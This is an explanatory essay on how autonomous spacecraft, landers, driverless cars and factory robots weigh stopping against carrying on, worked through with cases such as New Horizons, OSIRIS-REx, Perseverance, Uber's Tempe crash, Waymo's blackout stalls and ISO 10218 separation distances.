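Suppose the whole mission is worth 100 points. In early July, the observations lost by stopping might be worth 1 point and the rest of the mission 99, so the craft should stop if carrying on has more than a 1% chance of destroying it. At closest approach, the observations at stake might be worth 90 points and the rest only 10, so the craft should carry on unless the risk exceeds 90%. The threshold rises because stopping would lose more of the mission's value, even though the team values the craft and the science the same way in both weeks.

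The engineers therefore gave New Horizons a separate set of fault rules, called Encounter State, from seven days before closest approach until two days after. Under these rules, the craft responded to faults without suspending its commands. It stored the commands in the permanent memory of both computers, so it could rejoin the schedule about seven minutes after a restart. The team also scheduled every essential observation more than once, with the attempts far enough apart that one restart could not spoil them all.

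This preparation mattered as much as the decision to carry on. If the engineers had only switched off safe mode, a restarted computer might have had no way to determine what to do next. They also started the nine-day sequence early enough that, if a fault occurred just before it, they would have time to find the cause and rejoin the sequence before the essential observations. The July fault tested this plan, and the sequence still began on schedule on 7 July.

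Discover's *New Horizons Spacecraft Temporarily Loses Communication With Earth* reports nine safe modes in more than 3,000 days of flight. At that rate, the chance of a safe mode during the nine-day sequence would be just under 3%. Under the ordinary rules, the chance was probably higher, because the spacecraft had spent much of the cruise hibernating and now had to make 371 turns between targets.

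In 2012 and 2013 the team rehearsed the flyby in space, using nearly the same commands but keeping the ordinary fault rules. They also added a rule that a restart of the guidance computer, which normally did not trigger safe mode, would end the rehearsal. There was little to gain by continuing after a fault, because a rehearsal can be repeated.

The flyby plan still allowed for caution. The Planetary Society's *New Horizons* (2013) describes a backup plan in case the approach pictures revealed dangerous debris. For three hours around closest approach, the craft would fly with its dish antenna facing forward as a shield. This would limit where it could point its instruments, but it would keep observing.

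Entering orbit around a planet poses the same problem as a flyby. The spacecraft must fire its engine within a short window or it will fly past the planet, so if its computer restarts during the burn, it should usually restart the engine first and diagnose the fault afterwards.

### How OSIRIS-REx could call off its touchdown

NASA's OSIRIS-REx had a much better alternative to carrying on. It had to collect at least 60 g of material from the asteroid Bennu by touching the surface for a few seconds with a sampling head on an arm. Signals from Earth took 18.5 minutes to reach the craft, so it had to decide for itself whether to touch down.

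Engineers had designed it to arrive within 25 m of a chosen point, because they expected broad areas of fine gravel. Bennu turned out to be covered in boulders. Burns and Lauretta (2025), in *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points*, give the radius of the largest hazard-free areas as only 4 m. (Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, give 8 m.) Even with better navigation, the craft might miss an area that small, so the team added a check on the way down:

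1. The craft leaves orbit and descends for about four hours to an altitude of 125 m. If its next engine burn fails, this path carries it safely past the asteroid.
2. It compares camera images with a stored catalogue of surface features, works out its position and corrects its next two burns.
3. After the second burn, at about 50 m, it falls towards the surface at 10 cm/s and keeps updating its prediction of where it will touch.
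4. It lays the predicted point, with its uncertainty, over a *hazard map* and adds up the probability of touching somewhere dangerous.
5. At 5 m, just under a minute before contact, it backs away if that probability is above a threshold. Otherwise it carries on.

Because the craft could tip by up to 25 degrees on contact, the hazard map marks both the boulders and the ground from which the craft might hit one as it tipped or backed away.

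To compare sites, the engineers set the threshold so that the total probability of an unsafe contact was 0.5%, half the mission's 1% limit. At Nightingale, the site they eventually chose, the chance of an abort was then just under 8%. Howell (2020), in *NASA's OSIRIS-REx will play 'tag' with asteroid Bennu to collect samples today*, reports a later estimate of under 6%.

Some of those aborts would have been unnecessary, because the craft also had to avoid safe ground that was too close to a hazard. If half of the 8% would otherwise have ended in an unsafe contact, the check cuts the risk from 4.5% to 0.5% and causes two aborts for each unsafe contact it prevents.

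That is a good trade, because a bad touchdown could have ended the mission, while an abort would have meant a delay of nearly three months and some extra fuel. A second attempt, at a backup site called Osprey, could not happen before January 2021, according to the OSIRIS-REx mission's *OSIRIS-REx Begins its Countdown to TAG* (2020). The craft carried enough nitrogen for three attempts to stir up the surface and released it only on contact, so an abort would have used none.

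The check does have a weakness, which it shares with the collision probabilities that satellite operators use. Berry and colleagues expected the position error to have a standard deviation of no more than about 42 cm. If the craft were heading for the middle of a hazardous patch 25 cm in radius, the calculated chance of touching the patch would be about 16%. With twice the error, it would be about 4%. Under a threshold of, say, 5%, the craft would abort with the good data and touch down with the bad data. A separate limit on the position error would prevent this. (Beside a large hazard the problem doesn't arise, because more error makes an abort more likely.)

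### Choosing the failure that is easier to fix

The option to abort also affected the choice of sampling site. Nightingale had more fine material, but an abort there was about ten times as likely as at Osprey. With a 0.5% chance of an unsafe contact at each site, the first attempt would reach the surface safely about 91.5% of the time at Nightingale and 98.7% at Osprey. Osprey therefore offered a better chance of getting a sample on the first attempt only if a touch there was at least 93% as likely as one at Nightingale to collect enough material.

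The mission's planning board split over this point. Most members favoured Nightingale, but a minority preferred Osprey because they thought any touch would probably collect enough and distrusted the estimates of how much loose material each site would yield.

Burns and Lauretta, who led the mission, chose Nightingale. An abort would leave the craft ready to try again, but a poor sample would be hard to recognise. The mission required at least 60 g, and the planned method of weighing the sample had an uncertainty of ±45 g. Touching the surface would also disturb the features the craft navigated by, so a second attempt would have to go to the other site.

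On 20 October 2020, the spacecraft touched down within 1 m of its target and 3.5 cm from the predicted contact point, as Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022) report in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking*. It brought home 121.6 g of material. The navigation clearly worked, but one descent without an abort can't show whether the chance of an abort was 6% or 8%.

### Landings with no way back

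Once a lander enters the Martian atmosphere, it will reach the ground within minutes. It can't abort and try again later, so the only choice left is where it comes down.

Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater, among cliffs, rocks and dunes that a rover couldn't escape. It used *terrain-relative navigation*, which finds the lander's position by matching pictures of the ground to a map made from orbit. Matching starts as high as 4,200 m (Johnson, 2021, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*). The first three images correct for a position error of up to 3.2 km, and finer matches normally reduce the error to about 40 m within ten seconds. A second program then picks the safest landing point the craft can reach with its remaining fuel. Perseverance was required to land within 60 m of its chosen point and landed 5 m from it (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*).

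Before the landing, a NASA engineer put the chance of a safe touchdown at 80% to 85% without this system and 99% with it. The craft could still have landed if the system had failed, so even with a failure on one landing in 20, the overall chance of a safe landing would be about 98%. As with the rover, a wrong position reported with high confidence would be worse than no position, so the software throws out matches that are inconsistent with the rest.

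JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* explains that Jezero once seemed too hazardous for a landing and that terrain relative navigation made it a usable site. As at Nightingale, the engineers used better hazard avoidance to reach a more dangerous and more interesting place. Anyone who judged such a system only by whether landings became safer could miss most of its value.

Terrain-relative navigation avoids only the hazards on its map. To avoid smaller rocks, a lander has to look for them as it descends, and deciding when to commit to a site is difficult. The lander sees each site better as it gets lower, but it can reach fewer of them. Patel and colleagues built this trade-off into their simulations.

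Suppose a lander can either commit early to a site with a 90% chance of being safe or wait until it sees the ground clearly, but by then it can reach only two such sites. If the sites are independent, the chance that at least one is safe is 99%, so waiting helps. If they lie in the same boulder field and are either both safe or both dangerous, the chance is still 90%, and waiting uses up time and fuel without improving it.

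The lander also needs to estimate how safe the ground it sees is. *Stochastic Hazard Detection For Landing Under Topographic Uncertainty* (2023) calculates the probability that the slope and roughness at each point are within the lander's limits. The lander could touch down facing any direction, so the method uses the least favourable one. For roughness, it then takes the lowest probability among the points under the lander. This can overestimate the probability that the ground is smooth enough, because every point has to be. If 20 independent points are each 99% likely to be smooth enough, the lowest probability is 99%, but the chance that all 20 are is only 82%. Neighbouring patches of ground tend to be alike, so the true figure would usually lie between the two.

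### What went wrong on the Moon

In several recent lunar landings, the problem was measuring height rather than choosing a landing spot. Intuitive Machines' Odysseus tipped over in February 2024 after descending without its laser rangefinders, which could not fire because nobody had released a safety switch before launch. The company's next lander, Athena, ended up on its side in a crater in March 2025, which the company blamed on noisy altimeter readings, long shadows, and craters that looked different from those on its maps. In June 2025, ispace's Resilience crashed because its rangefinder started giving valid readings too late for the lander to brake. By contrast, Firefly's Blue Ghost used its hazard avoidance and landed upright in March 2025.

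These explanations come from the companies' own investigations, none of which identified a risk setting as the cause. A stricter limit on slopes or rocks would not have saved a lander without an accurate height measurement. A second, independent way to measure height may help more than a more cautious objective.

### When waiting stops being safe

When a system is uncertain, it should stop or back away if waiting preserves its options. Otherwise, it should carry on or take the least dangerous option left. The right fallback can change within a single mission, as it did for OSIRIS-REx.

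In early 2019, pictures showed that Bennu was throwing off particles while the craft was orbiting it. Leaving orbit would have been the obvious precaution but would have badly disrupted the schedule for mapping the surface. The team used the pictures to estimate how often particles might hit the craft and how hard, decided the danger was small, and kept the craft in orbit.

The team had planned to take about 13 days after touchdown to decide whether to stow the sample, and to weigh it first by spinning the craft with its arm out. But after two days, they saw material escaping past a flap that a rock had wedged open, and more leaked out each time the arm moved. The extra information was no longer worth the wait, so they skipped the weighing and stowed the sample without knowing how much they had.

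The return to Earth in September 2023 allowed no delay, because the craft had to release its sample capsule at an exact time, four hours before the capsule reached the atmosphere. If the craft had missed that moment, it would have carried the capsule into an orbit that passed closer to the Sun than it was designed to go. The team agreed in advance to release the capsule if the craft was able to do so and the predicted landing point was inside a set area of a military range in Utah. The second condition protected people on the ground, and the team would have kept to it even at the risk of losing the sample.

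## Cars and robots among people: when to go, slow down or stop

Unlike a lander, a driverless car or a factory robot can nearly always slow down or stop. But slowing down causes delays, and a car that stops in the wrong place can endanger other people on the road.

### The gap to the car in front

A car is safer if it leaves a wide gap to the car ahead, but wider gaps leave room for fewer cars on the road. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a rule for the smallest safe gap. The rule is part of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), Mobileye's set of driving rules.

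RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, as long as other drivers behave within certain assumptions. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway, for example, can't stop the cars around it from hitting it.

For one car following another, the worst case goes like this:

1. The front car, driving at speed u, brakes at its hardest rate c. It travels another u²/(2c) before it stops.
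2. The follower, driving at speed v, takes time ρ to respond. At worst it is accelerating at rate a, so it covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
3. The follower then brakes at rate b, which is gentler than c, and covers (v + aρ)²/(2b).

The smallest safe gap is the follower's total distance minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative:

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough. The follower brakes more gently, so it is the faster car after their speeds match, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

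Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during the 0.5 seconds it takes to respond. If the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² and the follower at 4 m/s², the gap has to be 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many 5 m long cars could pass in an hour at each gap.

| Follower brakes at | Front car brakes at up to | Smallest safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
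|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 6 m/s² | No limit | 47.0 m | 1,380 |

The assumption about the follower's brakes nearly halves the gap and raises the lane's capacity by two-thirds, without changing the penalty for delay or failure. But if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a car that leaves 22 m would hit the stopped car at about 12 m/s (44 km/h), a serious crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest separate values for rain, ice and snow.

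In the last row, the follower treats the front car as if it could stop dead, which they consider too defensive for normal traffic.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the car its response time and then requires it to brake at rate b or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than assumed and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved this for motion along the lane using a computer proof checker, but someone still has to choose values for the rule's parameters, such as the response time and braking rates.

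Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers in a car's driving rules, because those numbers determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one. A rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust would look very careful, but on a busy road the car might never change lanes. California's test for a deployment permit is that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term its regulations don't define, according to Inside Global Tech. So the company has to choose the numbers itself, and the regulator judges the result.

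### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

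The software had also failed. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. It didn't predict that she would cross, because she wasn't at a crossing. According to Smart Cities Dive, it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car didn't brake hard. Uber had built in a one-second delay, called *action suppression*, in which the software held back its braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The NTSB found that the situation was by then beyond what the braking system was specified to handle (quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News). Uber relied on the operator to step in, but the system wasn't designed to alert her, according to an early NTSB report quoted by Connecticut Public (2018).

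A second matters a great deal at that range. A car at 19 m/s, roughly the Uber car's speed, covers about 23 m in 1.2 seconds. If it brakes at 7 m/s² straight away, it reaches the pedestrian at about 6.5 m/s. If it waits a second first, it hits her at about 17.5 m/s. (This ignores the time that brakes take to build up force.)

Uber's worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes suddenly for nothing may cause a crash behind it. But suppose 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false and each sudden stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a rear-end collision. Braking for all 1,000 alarms would cause an average of 0.1 rear-end collisions and prevent or soften one collision with a pedestrian. On those figures the car should brake every time. There would have to be about ten times as many false alarms for each real one before the two risks were equal, and a rear-end collision is usually less deadly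 than hitting a pedestrian.

The delay made that comparison impossible because it put the preference for a smooth ride outside any objective. Like the rule that suppresses ACAS X alerts near the ground, the delay wouldn't show up in an audit of the costs or rewards.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks. Waymo's robotaxis stalled in junctions and blocked main roads. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that at least one city official said the cars got in the way of emergency vehicles.

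The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its choice first. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. This differs from the freezing robot problem, in which a robot finds no acceptable path, because the cars had a workable plan and were waiting for confirmation.

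Asking for help works well as a fallback when one car is confused, but poorly when a whole fleet is, and testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem. Suppose ten workers answer requests and each request takes one of them 30 seconds. They can then answer 1,200 an hour. At 300 requests an hour, hardly any car has to wait. At 1,500 an hour, the queue grows by 300 cars every hour, and after the first hour, a car making a new request waits 15 minutes.

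The stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Smart Cities Dive reports that during the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

*Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* reports that Waymo then announced a software update that would tell its cars about regional power cuts and let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". This makes the cars more assertive and probably safer in a blackout. A ten-second check may be worth having if it occasionally catches a mistake, but not a 15-minute check that leaves the car blocking a junction. The update also means more crossings depend on the car's own judgement, though. The 7,000 successful crossings are weaker evidence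 for that judgement than they seem, because they presumably include some that a person had confirmed.

### Roadworks and a freeway ban

Waymo had the opposite problem eleven months later, in November 2026, when three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past a "traffic break", in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo had already faced restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents in May.

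Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, although the order covers only California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second halt of the year. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) lists the five areas that lost freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

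A more cautious objective might not have prevented either kind of incident. If a car doesn't detect that a lane is closed, it won't treat the lane as dangerous, so a higher penalty for failure would barely change its behaviour. Passing the patrol cars could also have been a recognition failure, or it could have resulted from a reward for getting past slow traffic. It isn't clear from the public accounts which it was.

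The DMV's ban works in either case because it doesn't depend on what the car recognises. But it can also move trips onto longer routes on city streets. If a 10-mile freeway trip becomes a 13-mile trip on city streets, it is safer only if the freeway was more than 1.3 times as dangerous per mile as the streets. Even if the longer trip isn't safer, the ban could still be right, because a robotaxi in a work zone endangers people on foot who had good reason to think the lane was closed.

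### Letting the driver choose

Tesla lets drivers choose how assertively its software drives. In October 2025 it added a profile called Mad Max to its Full Self-Driving software, which needs constant human supervision. Mad Max drove faster and changed lanes more often than the other profiles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said it was asking Tesla for information and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

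The driver then knows who is to blame, but that doesn't determine how much risk a profile may impose on other road users. To limit that risk, profiles could differ only in ways that mainly affect the people in the car, such as how firmly it accelerates or whether it overtakes. The braking assumptions behind the safe gap would stay the same in every profile. Otherwise, a driver could move the car from the first row of the table above to the second with one tap on a screen.

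### What 271 million miles show

In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles and reports that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

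These figures imply about 1,026 expected injury crashes and 185 actual ones. With that many crashes, chance could shift the 82% reduction by only two or three percentage points. The main uncertainty is therefore the human benchmark, which has to match the roads, times and kinds of crash in Waymo's data. But a wrong benchmark could hardly explain the whole gap. If it were double the true human rate, the reduction would still be 64%, and the cars would be no safer than people only if it were more than five times the true rate.

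An independent insurance-industry study found a smaller advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The two percentages needn't conflict, because they cover different distances and probably different kinds of crash. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that autonomous cars' crash data are much harder to sort through than human drivers' data.

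All this is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the roads where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours, or 30 million miles. At roughly that rate, human drivers would have had only about nine fatal accidents in 271 million miles. Showing a rate a thousand times lower, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the public will demand, would take about 30 billion miles.

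Crash totals also leave out other harm, such as a stalled robotaxi delaying an ambulance. And a good average can hide poor performance in one situation, which is why the DMV could reasonably ban the cars from freeways less than two months after Waymo published its figures.

### How close a factory robot may come

Factories have stricter rules than roads for how close a machine may come to a person. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) revised it to include earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, and the formula for separation distance is now in a binding annex. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2011 edition listed the permitted methods without details.

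In one of those methods, *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people but not hard enough to hurt them. Another, *speed and separation monitoring*, forbids contact, so the robot has to slow down as a person approaches and stop before they can reach it. The smallest permitted distance is the sum of:

- how far the person could walk while the robot responds and brakes
- how far the robot moves before it starts braking
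- how far it moves while braking
- allowances for how far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them, and for errors in both positions

If the robot moves towards the person at speed v, responds in time T and brakes at rate a, the distance is

h × (T + v/a) + v × T + v²/(2a) + C,

where h is the person's walking speed and C combines the allowances. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a response time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.25 m. With these values, the distances are:

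| Robot's speed | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Allowance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.13 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.52 m | 1.10 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |

The controller uses the formula in reverse, to work out the robot's maximum speed from its distance to the nearest person. If that person is 0.94 m away, the robot may move towards them at up to 0.5 m/s, and at 0.49 m or less it has to stop.

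At most of these speeds, more than half the distance comes from assuming that the person is walking straight at the robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a walking speed of 0.8 m/s instead, because its workspace is small, and calculates a distance of 0.35 m for a robot moving at 0.3 m/s. With a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the same robot would need 0.53 m. As in RSS, much of the machine's caution depends on an assumption about someone else's behaviour.

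### What the distance costs

Parma and colleagues tested a standard version of this rule on a simulated robot arm that repeatedly picked up and placed objects near a recorded person. It averaged only 15% of its intended speed and completed 41 laps in just over four hours. Their own controller also measures how the person's movement is speeding up or slowing down, and lets the arm swerve slightly. It averaged 81% of the intended speed and completed 789 laps, although it missed 7% of the points the arm was supposed to reach. (At 15% of its intended speed the standard version should have managed nearly 150 laps, so average speed doesn't explain the whole difference.)

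In a test of the faster controller on a real arm, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough. The researchers suggest a larger allowance, which would use up some of the time gained.

A factory can also save time without changing the controller. Many robots stop when a laser scanner detects anyone within a fixed area of floor, called the *protective field*. A large field lets the robot move fast because it has room to brake, but people passing by keep stepping into it, and every stop delays the work. A small field causes fewer stops but requires the robot to move more slowly.

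Suppose a robot can run at 1 m/s with a 1.48 m field or at 0.5 m/s with a 0.94 m field, and each stop takes 20 seconds. If passers-by enter the large field 60 times an hour and the small one 10 times, the robot does 40 minutes of full-speed work per hour with the large field and the equivalent of about 28 with the small one. If twice as many people walk past, it does 20 minutes with the large field and about 27 with the small one. Both fields satisfy the distance formula, so the better choice depends only on the foot traffic.

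In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) measured that traffic with cameras at two working factories. They replayed the recorded movements against each permitted field and chose the field that caused the least lost time. In one factory, the safety distance could shrink from 1.74 m to 1.44 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two sites. A safety engineer reviews every proposal and the camera never controls the robot, so a tracking error can lead to a poor recommendation but can't switch off a safeguard.

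Two sites are too few to say what other factories would gain, and the researchers couldn't persuade more companies to take part. Changing an approved field requires a new risk assessment, and 9% wasn't enough to make reassessment attractive. In a survey the researchers cite, 75% of German companies that install such robots said that safety standards limit performance, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a robot already in use. Choosing the right field before the robot starts work would be easier.

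### When a stop is safe

Stopping suits a robot arm bolted to the floor better than almost any other machine, because people can walk away from it and the only loss is production. But an arm that stops while pressing someone against a wall keeps them trapped, so ISO's standard has requirements on trapping and on moving a robot without power.

A walking robot is harder to stop, because it can fall over if it freezes in mid-step. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that the robot's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. The robot may also be walking towards the person. The safe distance therefore has to be based on the longest measured stopping time, although even that time isn't certified.

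On a road, it helps to treat stopping and staying stopped as separate decisions. Wherever a car is, it should brake for a person in its path. Once the person has gone, a car that stays stopped is an obstacle and mostly delays others. If it blocks a lane for ten minutes on a street where ten cars a minute want to pass, it holds up 100 cars for an average of at least five minutes, or more than eight hours in total. An objective that penalizes only the car's own delay counts just ten minutes.

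California's rules now treat a stationary car as a possible hazard. Regulations adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of getting the message. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must report hard braking and immobilised cars. Reporting both is sensible because a company could otherwise reduce one by allowing more of the other.

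These rules depend on communication, which may fail in the same disaster that makes the rules necessary. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. A car therefore needs a fallback that works without a connection. If its path is clear, it can cross the junction slowly, pull over where a fire engine can still pass, and only then ask for help.
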